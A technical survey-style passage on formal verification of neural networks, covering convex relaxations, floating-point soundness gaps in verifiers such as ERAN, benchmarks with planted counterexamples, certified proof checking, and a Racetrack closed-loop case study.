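Since $a - b = x$, the neuron $c$ always equals $a$ and the output is always 0. One of $a$ and $b$ is always zero, so the possible pairs $(a, b)$ form an L along the two axes. The smallest convex set containing this L is a triangle, which includes the point $a = b = 0.5$. At that point $c = 0$ and the output is 0.5. Every convex set that contains the L also includes this point, so no analysis that passes a convex set from the first layer to the second can prove that the output is 0.

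Splitting the input at $x = 0$ solves this. On each half, the pairs lie on a single axis, which is convex, so the analysis is exact. Mao and colleagues show that splitting the input set into suitable convex pieces, or adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, makes multi-neuron relaxations complete in general. Single-neuron relaxations can't use the extra neurons in this way, and they need more pieces.

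### Why some problems are harder than others

A wider input set makes the approximation less precise in two ways. If a ReLU's input ranges over $[-r, r]$, the triangle reaches $r/2$ above the true graph at zero and has an area of $r^2/2$, so doubling the range doubles the largest error and quadruples the area. A wider input set also makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds its own error.

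These errors compound with depth because a loose bound in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes the triangles there larger. According to Müller and colleagues, the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the experiments, every method in the table proves fewer images robust on 9×200 than on 6×200, but DeepPoly proves more on 9×100 than on 6×100. The networks also differ in their weights and in how many images are actually robust, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth.

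How a network was trained probably affects verification time more than its size does. RefineZono took 193 seconds per image on the DiffAI-trained MNIST ConvBig network and 748 seconds on the normally trained ConvSmall, even though ConvBig has at least nine times as many neurons and the solver settings were the same. ConvBig left few unstable neurons for the solver to work on.

Training networks to be provably robust makes them less accurate. One of the networks that Salman and colleagues trained for provable robustness at $\epsilon = 0.3$ misclassified 39% of unmodified MNIST digits, and the ResNet in the table above classifies only 290 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Salman and colleagues also point out that a loose relaxation can be good enough for training. At the time, a method based on intervals, the loosest domain, gave some of the best provable accuracy because the training adapted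 the networks to it.

A problem with few inputs can still be hard if their ranges are wide. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, tested this on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They fixed every input except the two that describe the other aircraft's position, then tried to map which positions lead to which advice. Their method computes the map exactly by finding every region on which the network is linear. For comparison, they divided the two-dimensional input space into a grid and ran DeepPoly on each cell.

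The exact method took between 10 and 13 seconds for each of eight scenarios. With 10,000 cells, DeepPoly took between 127 and 153 seconds, and its map was still imprecise. Sotoudeh and Thakur judge this from plots and give no error figure, but the plots do get closer to the exact map as the grid gets finer. The imprecision is partly explained by the network's 30,769 to 38,965 linear regions, more than three times the number of cells in even the finest grid. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that DeepPoly was designed for a different task, answering yes-or-no questions about small regions with many inputs.

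Some recent work changes what the analysis reports instead of tightening the bounds. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) applies abstraction to the safety test itself, so that a verifier can give graded answers instead of only "safe" or "unsafe". This could make imprecise results more useful and reduce the number of refinement steps, but the problem remains NP-complete in the worst case. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) tracks a probability distribution over the inputs through the network. This suits questions about how likely an output is, whereas ERAN's domains don't represent how likely each input is.

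## Do the proofs survive computer arithmetic?

The soundness proofs for DeepZ and DeepPoly are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round almost every result. Anyone who relies on a verdict of "proved" is therefore accepting three separate claims:

- *The mathematics is sound.* Each abstract transformer covers every value that its operation can produce over the real numbers.
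- *The verifier's own calculations are safe.* Rounding inside the verifier never makes a bound tighter than the mathematics allows.
- *The deployed network behaves as the proof says.* The program that runs the network also rounds, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the function $N$ in the proof.

### How the order of additions changes a sum

Most machine-learning software computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. This format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the following sum in one of their proofs. In 32-bit arithmetic,

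$$(1 + 1) + 16{,}777{,}216 = 16{,}777{,}218,$$
$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

In the second line, the exact result of the first addition is 16,777,217. The format can't represent this number, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give the correct answer, 16,777,218.

A neuron's value is also a sum, often with hundreds of terms. The order in which a computer adds them depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. A graphics processor splits a sum among many parallel units, and the order can change between runs.

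Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where the function returns 0.9375 for $x = 15$ and about 0.93749994 for an $x$ about 0.000003 larger.

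### What ERAN protects against

DeepPoly and DeepZ run on a CPU in 64-bit arithmetic. To stay sound, they round the small intervals they use as coefficients outward. They also use a technique that Antoine Miné published in 2004, which widens the result of every addition. For each operand with range $[l, u]$, the result grows in both directions by

$$\max(|l|, |u|)\cdot 2^{-p},$$

where $p$ is 52 for 64-bit numbers and 23 for 32-bit numbers. A further, tiny term covers numbers very close to zero. The extra width is meant to cover rounding in the network's own additions as well as in the verifier's.

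This protection ends at Gurobi, the commercial solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use, which does its own floating-point arithmetic.

In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, showed that this gap matters. They fooled a complete verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its solver. Szász and colleagues later tried the same attack on ERAN. DeepPoly and DeepZ resisted it, but RefinePoly, though more precise than DeepPoly, reported false proofs. RefineZono's run ended in a solver error.

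Also in 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used floating-point error to attack verified networks. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Other verifiers offer weaker guarantees about floating-point arithmetic than ERAN does. α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly competition in 2025 and 2026, computes its bounds with ordinary floating-point numbers. According to Szász and colleagues, it ignores rounding errors completely. MN-BaB adds a small constant in some places to allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited the claim to runs on a CPU.

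### The 2025 study

Szász and colleagues asked whether a verifier that is sound for the mathematical network is also sound for the deployed one. They took a small convolutional MNIST network, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and made modified versions whose behaviour depends on the numerical environment. A modified network matches the original's 98.11% accuracy on the test images in some environments, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in others.

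One network misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic but works normally in 64-bit arithmetic. Three others, Order1, Order2 and Order3, are sensitive to the order of additions. The researchers ran these three in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Order1 misbehaved in five combinations, Order2 in one and Order3 in none. With one library on the GPU, switching from single images to batches of ten raised Order1's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

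Szász and colleagues then ran the verifiers on the first 100 test images. The table shows the share of these images that each ERAN method reported as robust. For the modified networks, they consider 0% the only correct result.

| Network | DeepPoly | DeepZ | RefinePoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic | 96% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
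| Order1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Order2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Order3 | 96% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

On the 32-bit test, all four methods gave the same figures as for the original network, so none of them detected the misbehaviour. On Order3, RefinePoly stopped with an error for the four images that DeepPoly could not verify.

ERAN did better than MIPVerify, MN-BaB and two methods from α,β-CROWN. All five passed on Order1 and failed on the precision test and Order3, but only ERAN passed on Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute this success to luck. ERAN's intervals are wider, and it may also add the terms in a different order.

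The three-number sum shows why this can happen even when the verifier makes no arithmetic mistakes. If an interval analysis adds $1 + 1$ first, every step is exact and it returns the single value 16,777,218. That is the correct real-number answer, but a 32-bit program that adds in the other order gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the environment allows every order of addition, then for some inputs and some order, interval analysis gives bounds that exclude a value the program can produce. DeepPoly and DeepZ have the same problem because they do little more than interval arithmetic on a sum of constants.

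With the 32-bit setting, Miné's extra width is 2 for a number of this size, which is enough to cover the missing value when there are two 1s but not when there are nine. With the 64-bit setting, the width is about 0.000000004, far too small to cover what a 32-bit program loses. ERAN ran with 64-bit arithmetic, so its bounds did not account for a 32-bit network.

In the precision test, ERAN's verdicts were correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the 32-bit program. Since 32 bits is the usual default, a user could easily verify a network at one precision and run it at another. The seriousness of the Order3 failure is more debatable, because nobody has observed the misbehaviour in practice. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, since it is very hard to list all the orders that a complex environment might use.

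The study uses networks designed to be as sensitive as possible, so it doesn't measure how often rounding changes the verdict on an ordinary network. Its results are relevant to networks from an untrusted supplier. If the user trained the network, the danger is probably limited to inputs where two scores are nearly equal. Sanjif Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing the order of operations can be enough to produce adversarial inputs. But the small network from the earlier sections has a proved margin of at least 1, and rounding errors in a 32-bit computation of that size are around a millionth.

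### Three ways to close the gap

One way to keep the proofs valid is to fix the deployment environment, so that the program always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding. An interval analysis that follows the same steps is then sound for that program. Szász and colleagues prove this by induction. At each addition, the analysis rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the program's rounded result stays between them.

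But the user then has to control every detail of the environment, and can't let a graphics processor choose the order of additions. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't contain enough of these details, as Manino and colleagues point out, so the verifier would need to get them from somewhere else.

A verifier could also model the environment in its proof, so that the bounds cover every order in which the program might add the numbers. Szász and colleagues doubt that this is practical. The verifier would only need to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but no simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, always finds them. The researchers suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard.

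This may be too pessimistic, because an over-approximation doesn't need the exact extremes. A standard bound from numerical analysis covers every order at once. In a sum of $n$ numbers, each number goes through at most $n - 1$ additions, and each addition changes its result by a relative error of at most $u$, which is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. So the total error is at most

$$\big((1 + u)^{n-1} - 1\big)\sum_i |x_i|.$$

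For the three-number sum, this bound is very slightly more than 2, and the actual error is 2. For 1,000 numbers, the bound is about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. The verifier would have to carry such errors through all the later layers, which would make its analysis less precise. It would also need separate bounds for fast convolution methods that do more than reorder additions. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

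The most direct way to account for computer arithmetic is to verify the code itself. Tools for checking C programs already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, and the program fixes the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested how well such tools handle neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer for each program in advance, for example because they had built the program to have that answer or had tested every possible input.

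Eight leading software verifiers, run with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition, gave a correct verdict on an average of 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. They reached no verdict on the rest. So roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also had trouble with functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the program's math library. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions hardly helped. By comparison, verifiers that treat the network as a real-valued function can handle more than a million neurons on some properties.

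Most of the tools got much better between 2023 and 2024, after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. The second version, which has been in the official test set of the yearly software verification competition since the 2026 edition, has had a smaller effect so far.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Even with perfect arithmetic, a programming error can make a verifier give wrong answers. A false "proved" is hard to notice because, on a difficult property, there may be no other verifier that can prove it and no attack that can refute it. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set of vision-transformer tests as proved. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

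In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deal with this by planting their own counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the surrounding box. They then train the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label at every point an attack tries. These two goals conflict, which makes the training difficult. They make the network only barely wrong at the planted point, since a clear mistake would be easier to find. They also train it against attacks from the last 300 rounds of training, because otherwise it tends to become vulnerable to earlier ones again.

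Afterwards, they run much stronger attacks and keep only the counterexamples that these attacks miss. This leaves 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports one of the 206 properties as proved is wrong. The benchmark also includes properties without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, though not ERAN:

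- On two networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs. On one of these networks, each of them "proved" all nine false properties when it split neurons into cases.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on a tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in the interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.
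- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs. However, neither of them supports the vision transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library that the two tools use to compute bounds. Its code for average-pooling layers was correct only for windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without warning in other cases. Anyone who took the two verifiers' agreement as confirmation would have been misled. The library's developers have fixed the error.

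A version of SoundnessBench has since become part of the yearly competition. In 2025 it contained 50 properties, all of which have counterexamples, according to its developers. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample to every one, but CORA, another verifier, reported 18 properties as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted all these answers as correct when they allowed no numerical tolerance, even where the answers contradicted each other. With a small tolerance, they counted all 30 "proved" verdicts as errors.

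This is probably because the planted counterexamples are so close to the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues measured average distances of 0.00026 and 0.00073 on two of the original networks. At such points, rounding may determine which label the network assigns, so the 2025 results don't clearly show whether CORA and NeuralSAT had bugs.

The 2026 edition had 60 properties, only some of which had planted counterexamples, and its rules for checking counterexamples were stricter. The figures below come from Ladner and colleagues.

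| Verifier | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty can also mean that a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's eight penalties aren't necessarily false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the benchmark, so the high number of counterexamples α,β-CROWN found is weak evidence that it searches better than the other tools. Vibecheck received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in about two months.

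Other tests with known answers include one by Edoardo Manino, which encodes each logical formula as a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. The verifier ACT also uses a little computation to check its own bounds, by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the bounds contain the resulting values. These tests can reveal errors, but a verifier that passes them may still have others.

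### Checking the transformers by machine

A stronger approach is to prove that the verifier's rules are correct. Until recently, experts wrote these proofs by hand for each new analyzer, as Singh and colleagues did for DeepPoly. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is an attempt to automate them.

The rules are hard to check mainly because they must be sound for every possible network. Checking them on one architecture doesn't guarantee that they are sound for another, and there are infinitely many architectures. Treating the architecture as unknown doesn't work well either, because a modest network with 10,000 neurons could have around 100 million connections, and the checker would have to reason about all of them. Linear bounds like DeepPoly's, which link neurons to one another, make this even harder.

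The symbolic checker that rejects unsound transformers written by a language model also protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but a programmer can still implement a correct transformer incorrectly. The auto_LiRPA error was of this kind, since the rule was correct for the layers its programmers had in mind.

### Proofs that another program can check

Proving a whole verifier correct is usually impractical because verifiers are large programs written for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends having the verifier produce a proof with each "proved" verdict. A much simpler program can then check the proof, and users need to trust only the checker.

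The small network shows what such a proof can look like. To prove that $x_{11}$ always exceeds $x_{12}$, assume the opposite and list the relevant constraints:

$$x_{11} \le x_{12}, \qquad x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1, \qquad x_{12} = x_{10}, \qquad x_9 \ge 0.$$

Combining the constraints gives $1 \le 0$, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The verifier may need a long search to find the weights, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

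*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extends this to networks with ReLUs, using Marabou. The proof is a tree with the original question at its root. Each branching splits a case in two, and each leaf contains a contradiction. The checker confirms that the root matches the question, then checks every step in the tree. If rounding has caused Marabou to report "proved" wrongly, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. Sometimes the check fails because the proof is faulty, even though the verdict is right. For such cases, the paper suggests passing the question at that leaf to a slower solver that uses sound arithmetic.

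Marabou's original proof checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so rounding errors could still affect its results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The new checker's code has formal guarantees, including a machine-checked proof of the Farkas lemma.

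These proofs started with Marabou and don't help with verifiers that can't produce them. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof for every "proved" verdict as a longer-term goal of the competition. Such a proof would still be about the network as a mathematical function, unless it also described the arithmetic of the program that runs the network.

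## Racetrack: proving that a program steered by a network reaches its goal

All the properties so far concern a single evaluation of a network. A network that steers a vehicle is evaluated repeatedly in a closed loop, where each output changes the state that becomes the next input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such a network can be locally robust at every step and still steer into danger, because small errors add up over a long run. They describe checks of single decisions as the most mature kind of verification for these networks. Proofs about whole runs need far more computation, and their bounds tend to get looser as the run gets longer.

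In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), Christakis, Eniser and colleagues studied a closed loop in which a C program calls a network to steer a simulated vehicle, and tried to prove that the vehicle always reaches its goal without crashing. They combined an existing program analyzer, Crab, with a network analyzer, which could be either ERAN or DeepSymbol. The results in this section come from the combination with DeepSymbol.

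### The game and the program

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game, and AI researchers now use it as a test problem for automated decision-making. A vehicle moves on a grid of free cells, obstacles and goal cells. Its state consists of a position $(x, y)$ and a velocity $(d_x, d_y)$, all whole numbers. At each step the driver picks an acceleration $(a_x, a_y)$, where each part is $-1$, 0 or 1, so there are nine choices. The vehicle then moves as follows:

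$$d_x' = d_x + a_x, \quad d_y' = d_y + a_y, \qquad x' = x + d_x', \quad y' = y + d_y'.$$

The vehicle crashes if it leaves the grid or crosses an obstacle on the way to its new cell. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues describe this test for a closely related model of the game in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*. A vehicle at $(3, 5)$ with velocity $(2, 0)$ and acceleration $(1, 1)$ gets the velocity $(3, 1)$ and moves to $(6, 6)$. On the way it passes through $(4, 5)$ and $(5, 6)$, the cells closest to the straight line, and it crashes if either contains an obstacle.

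The C program has about 400 lines and works roughly like this:

1. Choose a start cell that is neither an obstacle nor a goal, and set the result to "stuck".
2. Run the network on the current state to get an acceleration.
3. Move the vehicle. If it crashed, set the result to "crash", and if it reached a goal cell, set it to "goal".
4. Go back to step 2, unless the result has changed or the vehicle has made 50 moves.

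The property to prove is that the result is "goal" at the end.

The network is fully connected and small compared with those in the earlier sections, with four layers and 64 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Its 14 inputs describe the vehicle's position, the size and direction of its velocity, and its distances to goals and obstacles. Its nine outputs are confidence values for the nine accelerations and add up to 1. The program normally uses the acceleration with the highest value.

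Christakis and colleagues trained separate networks for each of three maps. The barto-small map measures 12 by 35 cells and has 233 possible start cells, barto-big measures 30 by 33 and has 549, and ring, a loop-shaped track, measures 45 by 50 and has 685.

### Two kinds of noise

With a fixed start cell and no noise, the vehicle has only one possible path, so running the program once would show whether it reaches the goal. Christakis and colleagues made the task harder by adding noise, a common practice in reinforcement learning.

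*Environment noise* means that the program may replace the network's acceleration with zero, so the vehicle keeps its old velocity, as it might on a slippery road. In practice this happens with a small probability, but a proof has to cover every case. If the noise could occur everywhere, no start cell would be provably safe. The program therefore switches it off when the vehicle is within a set distance of an obstacle. The experiments use distances of 3, 2 and 1 cells, and the shortest distance allows the most noise.

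*Network noise* means that the program may use any acceleration whose confidence is above a threshold, which is 0.25 in the experiments. Since the confidences add up to 1, at most three of them can exceed 0.25 at once. But the analysis only has upper bounds on the confidences, and more than three upper bounds can exceed 0.25. Loose bounds therefore make the analysis include moves that the program would never make.

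Two possible moves at each of 50 steps allow up to $2^{50}$ paths from a single start cell, or about $10^{15}$. Three moves would allow up to $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Christakis and colleagues call enumerating the paths intractable, so they reason about sets of paths instead.

However, many of these paths pass through the same states, so there are far fewer states than paths. On barto-small, a 12-by-35 grid, a vehicle that has just made a move inside the grid has a speed of at most 11 in one direction and 34 in the other, which gives fewer than 700,000 combinations of position and velocity. Ring has fewer than 20 million. A search that remembers the states it has already visited could probably settle the question exactly on these maps. Baier, Christakis and colleagues mention in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* that standard model checking, which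 explores all the states of a model, works on small cases of Racetrack. So Racetrack didn't really need this method, but it is a reasonable place to try it out. Christakis and colleagues stress that their contribution is the method for analysing programs that call networks, and that Racetrack is only the test.

### How the two analyses work together

Crab is also based on abstract interpretation. It works on LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces from C. For each point in the program, Crab computes a description $d$ that covers all the values the variables can have there. It analyzes the body of a loop repeatedly, adding newly reachable values to the description until another round adds none. The description then holds for every pass through the loop.

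Crab has no rule for neural networks. At a call $o = N(i_1, \dots, i_n)$, it could discard the old value of $o$ and allow any new one. This is sound, but the analysis must then assume that the vehicle may accelerate in any direction at any time. Analysing the network on its own isn't enough either, because the analysis would have to allow every possible input, including states the vehicle never reaches.

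Christakis and colleagues therefore let each analysis restrict the other. At every call, the following happens:

1. Crab extracts what $d$ records about the network's inputs.
2. An interface converts this into the form that the network analyzer uses, turning whole numbers into scaled floating-point numbers.
3. The network analyzer computes bounds on the nine confidence values.
4. The interface converts these bounds into a set of possible accelerations.
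5. Crab continues with these accelerations as the only possible values of $o$.

If $N^\#$ stands for the network analyzer, the description after the call is

$$\mathrm{forget}(d, o) \;\sqcap\; \mathrm{convert}^{-1}\Big(N^\#\big(\mathrm{convert}(\mathrm{project}(d, i_1, \dots, i_n))\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{project}$ keeps only the information about the listed variables and $\sqcap$ is the meet of two descriptions. As with the layers of a network, the result is sound if each part is. The conversions meet this condition because they may add values but never remove any.

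Step 4 can lose precision. Suppose the network analyzer returns $[0.5, 0.7]$ for one acceleration, $[0.2, 0.55]$ for a second and $[0.1, 0.3]$ for a third. The third can't have the highest confidence, since the first always has at least 0.5. The bounds don't rule out the second, so a sound interface has to keep it, even if the network never gives it the highest confidence. Crab then applies both accelerations, which gives a larger set of positions and velocities for the next call. A loose bound at one step can therefore enlarge the input set at the next, and this can repeat for up to 50 steps.

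Apart from these conversions, the method requires only a sound analysis that takes a set of inputs and bounds the network's outputs, so ERAN and DeepSymbol are interchangeable here. Both tools were built mainly to check robustness, but Christakis and colleagues only had to write a thin wrapper around each.

### Keeping alternatives apart

The set of possible moves has to be passed back to Crab without losing too much precision. Christakis and colleagues give an example in which a program numbers the moves from 0 to 7, and the network analyzer finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If Crab describes variables with intervals, it has to use $[1, 7]$, the smallest interval containing both. It would then also have to consider moves 2 to 6, one of which might run into a wall. In Racetrack, this loss of precision made the proofs fail.

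They therefore used Boxes, a domain that can express alternatives. *Disjunctive Interval Analysis*, by Gange, Navas and colleagues, defines the domain's elements as finite unions of boxes, where a box gives each variable a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither. The set $\{1, 7\}$ is the union of two boxes that each contain one number. The domain can also express conditions such as "if $x \ge 2$, then $y$ lies between 0 and 4". For example, it can record that a vehicle has one velocity in one part of the map and another elsewhere.

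Unlike the shapes inside ERAN, these unions need not be convex. An earlier example showed that a convex set containing an L must also contain points between its two arms, and the interval $[1, 7]$ has the same problem. A union of boxes can leave the gap open, but the number of boxes can grow quickly. *Boxes*, a paper that presents an implementation of the domain, notes that storing a set of boxes directly often doesn't scale, and instead uses decision diagrams, which can share parts that several boxes have in common.

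The map caused another problem because the program stores it in an array and looks up cells to check whether the vehicle has hit an obstacle. Many array analyses use one description for a large group of elements, which would mix free cells with obstacles. Even an analysis that tracks every element separately has to combine all the elements the index might refer to.

The compiler makes this worse by turning a two-dimensional array into a one-dimensional one. Suppose the program stores barto-small row by row, and the vehicle is in column 5 of either row 1 or row 2, counting from 0. With 12 cells per row, the index is $12 \cdot 1 + 5 = 17$ or $12 \cdot 2 + 5 = 29$. An analysis that keeps only the range of the row number gets every index from 17 to 29. This range includes the first five cells of row 2, which are all obstacles, so the analysis would report a possible crash even though both cells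 where the vehicle could be are free.

Christakis and colleagues solved this by giving array reads their own small analysis, as they had done for the network call. The analysis lists the actual combinations of row and column, looks up each one, and returns the set of values. This works only because the program never changes these arrays after filling them at the start.

In their example, an array contains 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the index is between 0 and 6. Looking up the seven possible elements gives the set $\{0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8\}$. Even if Crab then stores this set as the interval $[0, 8]$, it can prove that the looked-up value is less than 13. An analysis that described the whole array at once would have to include 13.

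### What the colours mean

The researchers ran a separate analysis for each start cell and coloured the cell according to the outcome:

- *Green*: the analysis proved that the vehicle reaches a goal within 50 moves, whatever the noise does.
- *Blue*: the analysis proved that the vehicle doesn't crash within 50 moves, but not that it reaches a goal.
- *Red*: the analysis could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash.

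A red cell therefore means "unknown" and doesn't show that a crash is possible. The method doesn't search for counterexamples, so it never returns "violated". Baier and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, likewise write that red means no property could be verified.

The project's web page, Perspicuous Computing's *Safety Verification*, is less careful and describes red cells as ones where the vehicle crashes into walls and blue cells as ones where it hangs indefinitely. The analysis doesn't prove either claim. From a blue cell, the vehicle might always reach the goal even if the analysis can't show it, or it might crash on move 51.

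A cell's colour applies to a drive that starts in that cell. Some maps have a red cell in the middle of green ones, which is consistent because a vehicle that starts in a neighbouring cell may never enter the red one, or may enter it at a different speed and in a safe direction.

### What the analysis proved

Christakis and colleagues ran Crab alone on all three maps at all three levels of environment noise. It proved nothing, and every start cell was red. Replacing Boxes with general polyhedra didn't change this.

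A more precise program analyzer than Crab would not have helped, because any analyzer that ignores the network has to allow every acceleration, and some sequences of accelerations really do lead to a crash. For example, a vehicle that starts at rest and keeps accelerating in one direction covers $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ cells in ten moves, which is more than the length of any of the maps. The comparison shows that the proof needs information about the network, but it is a weak test of how precise the combined analysis is.

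With the combination, the analysis proved that, for well-trained networks and the mildest environment noise, the vehicle reaches a goal from about 93% of the start cells on barto-small, 83% on barto-big and 73% on ring. Christakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysis is highly precise. That may be right, but they don't report how many of the other cells are actually unsafe, so the percentages don't show whether the remaining proofs failed because the analysis was imprecise or because the network steered badly.

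The environment noise in this experiment is also limited, because it is off wherever an obstacle is at most three cells away. Much of the ring track is five cells wide with walls on both sides, so even the middle lane is only three cells from a wall and has no noise.

When Christakis and colleagues allowed noise closer to the walls, the analysis proved fewer cells safe, as they expected, and the time per cell hardly changed. Network noise had a much larger effect than the mildest environment noise. With a threshold of 0.25, the share of green cells was 73% on barto-small, 20% on barto-big and 28% on ring. More noise creates more ways to crash, so some of these proofs must fail however precise the analysis is. With network noise, loose bounds can also add moves, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

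#### Training quality

The researchers trained the networks by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties which action to take, and then measured each network's average reward over 100 drives from random start cells. A good network averaged more than 70% of the highest possible reward, a moderate one about 50% and a poor one about 30%.

The analysis proved fewer cells safe for moderate networks than for good ones, and fewer still for poor ones. This is encouraging, since a useful verifier should accept good networks more often than poor ones. The one exception was barto-big, where the poor network had more blue cells than the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect this is because training penalised crashing more than getting stuck, so a network may first learn only to avoid crashes. They also mention randomness in the training as a possible cause.

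For moderate and poor networks, the running time varied without a clear pattern, even between maps of different sizes. For instance, a badly trained network may steer in circles, which affects how long the analysis takes.

#### Lookahead

In another experiment, the program checked the network's decisions before acting on them. It simulated a number of further moves with the network's accelerations, and if the simulation led to a crash, it reversed the direction of the acceleration for the current move. This resembles a *shield*, a safeguard that overrides a controller's unsafe actions. Christakis and colleagues tested it on barto-small with a moderate network, because a good one would need it less.

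| Extra moves simulated | Average time per start cell | Share of time spent on the network analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 min 35 s | 45% |
| 1 | 1 h 12 min 20 s | 15% |
| 3 | 1 h 47 min 5 s | 11% |

Lookahead made some more cells provable, but a few were proved with one extra move of lookahead and not with three. Christakis and colleagues attribute these failures to the added complexity, since lookahead can make the vehicle safer while making the program harder to analyse.

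Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 11 to 12 minutes of network analysis per cell in all three cases, even though the program calls the network more often with lookahead. Nearly all of the extra time went into analysing the C code around the network. When the network is this small, the surrounding program can easily be harder to analyse than the network itself.

### How much a green cell guarantees

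Each proof starts from one exact state. Christakis and colleagues defend this by noting that many reinforcement-learning environments also have a single start state. They covered the maps by running the analysis once per cell. But a real vehicle's sensors measure its position and speed only approximately, so a proof would have to start from a region of states. The sets of states would then be larger from the first move on, and the approximations would probably be looser.

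The program's variables are all whole numbers because Crab, like most program analyzers, has difficulty with floating-point arithmetic. Only the network and its analysis use floating-point numbers. Using whole numbers for the vehicle's position makes it practical to list every cell the vehicle might be in, which the special treatment of arrays relies on. A program that stored positions as floating-point numbers would need a different approach, as would a physical system whose motion follows differential equations.

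Because the vehicle has at most 50 moves to reach a goal, Crab can check whether it did so as an ordinary condition at the end of the program. Without that limit, the property would be hard to refute, because a vehicle that hasn't arrived yet might still do so later.

A proof also doesn't account for how likely the noise is. If the vehicle crashes only when its acceleration fails ten times in a row, the start cell can't be green, even though the danger may be negligible. Baier and colleagues describe a complementary method, deep statistical model checking, which simulates many drives from each cell and estimates the probability of reaching the goal safely. It can tell a cell with a 99% chance of success from one with a 25% chance, both of which would be red here. But its results are estimates, and a very rare crash may never occur in the simulations.

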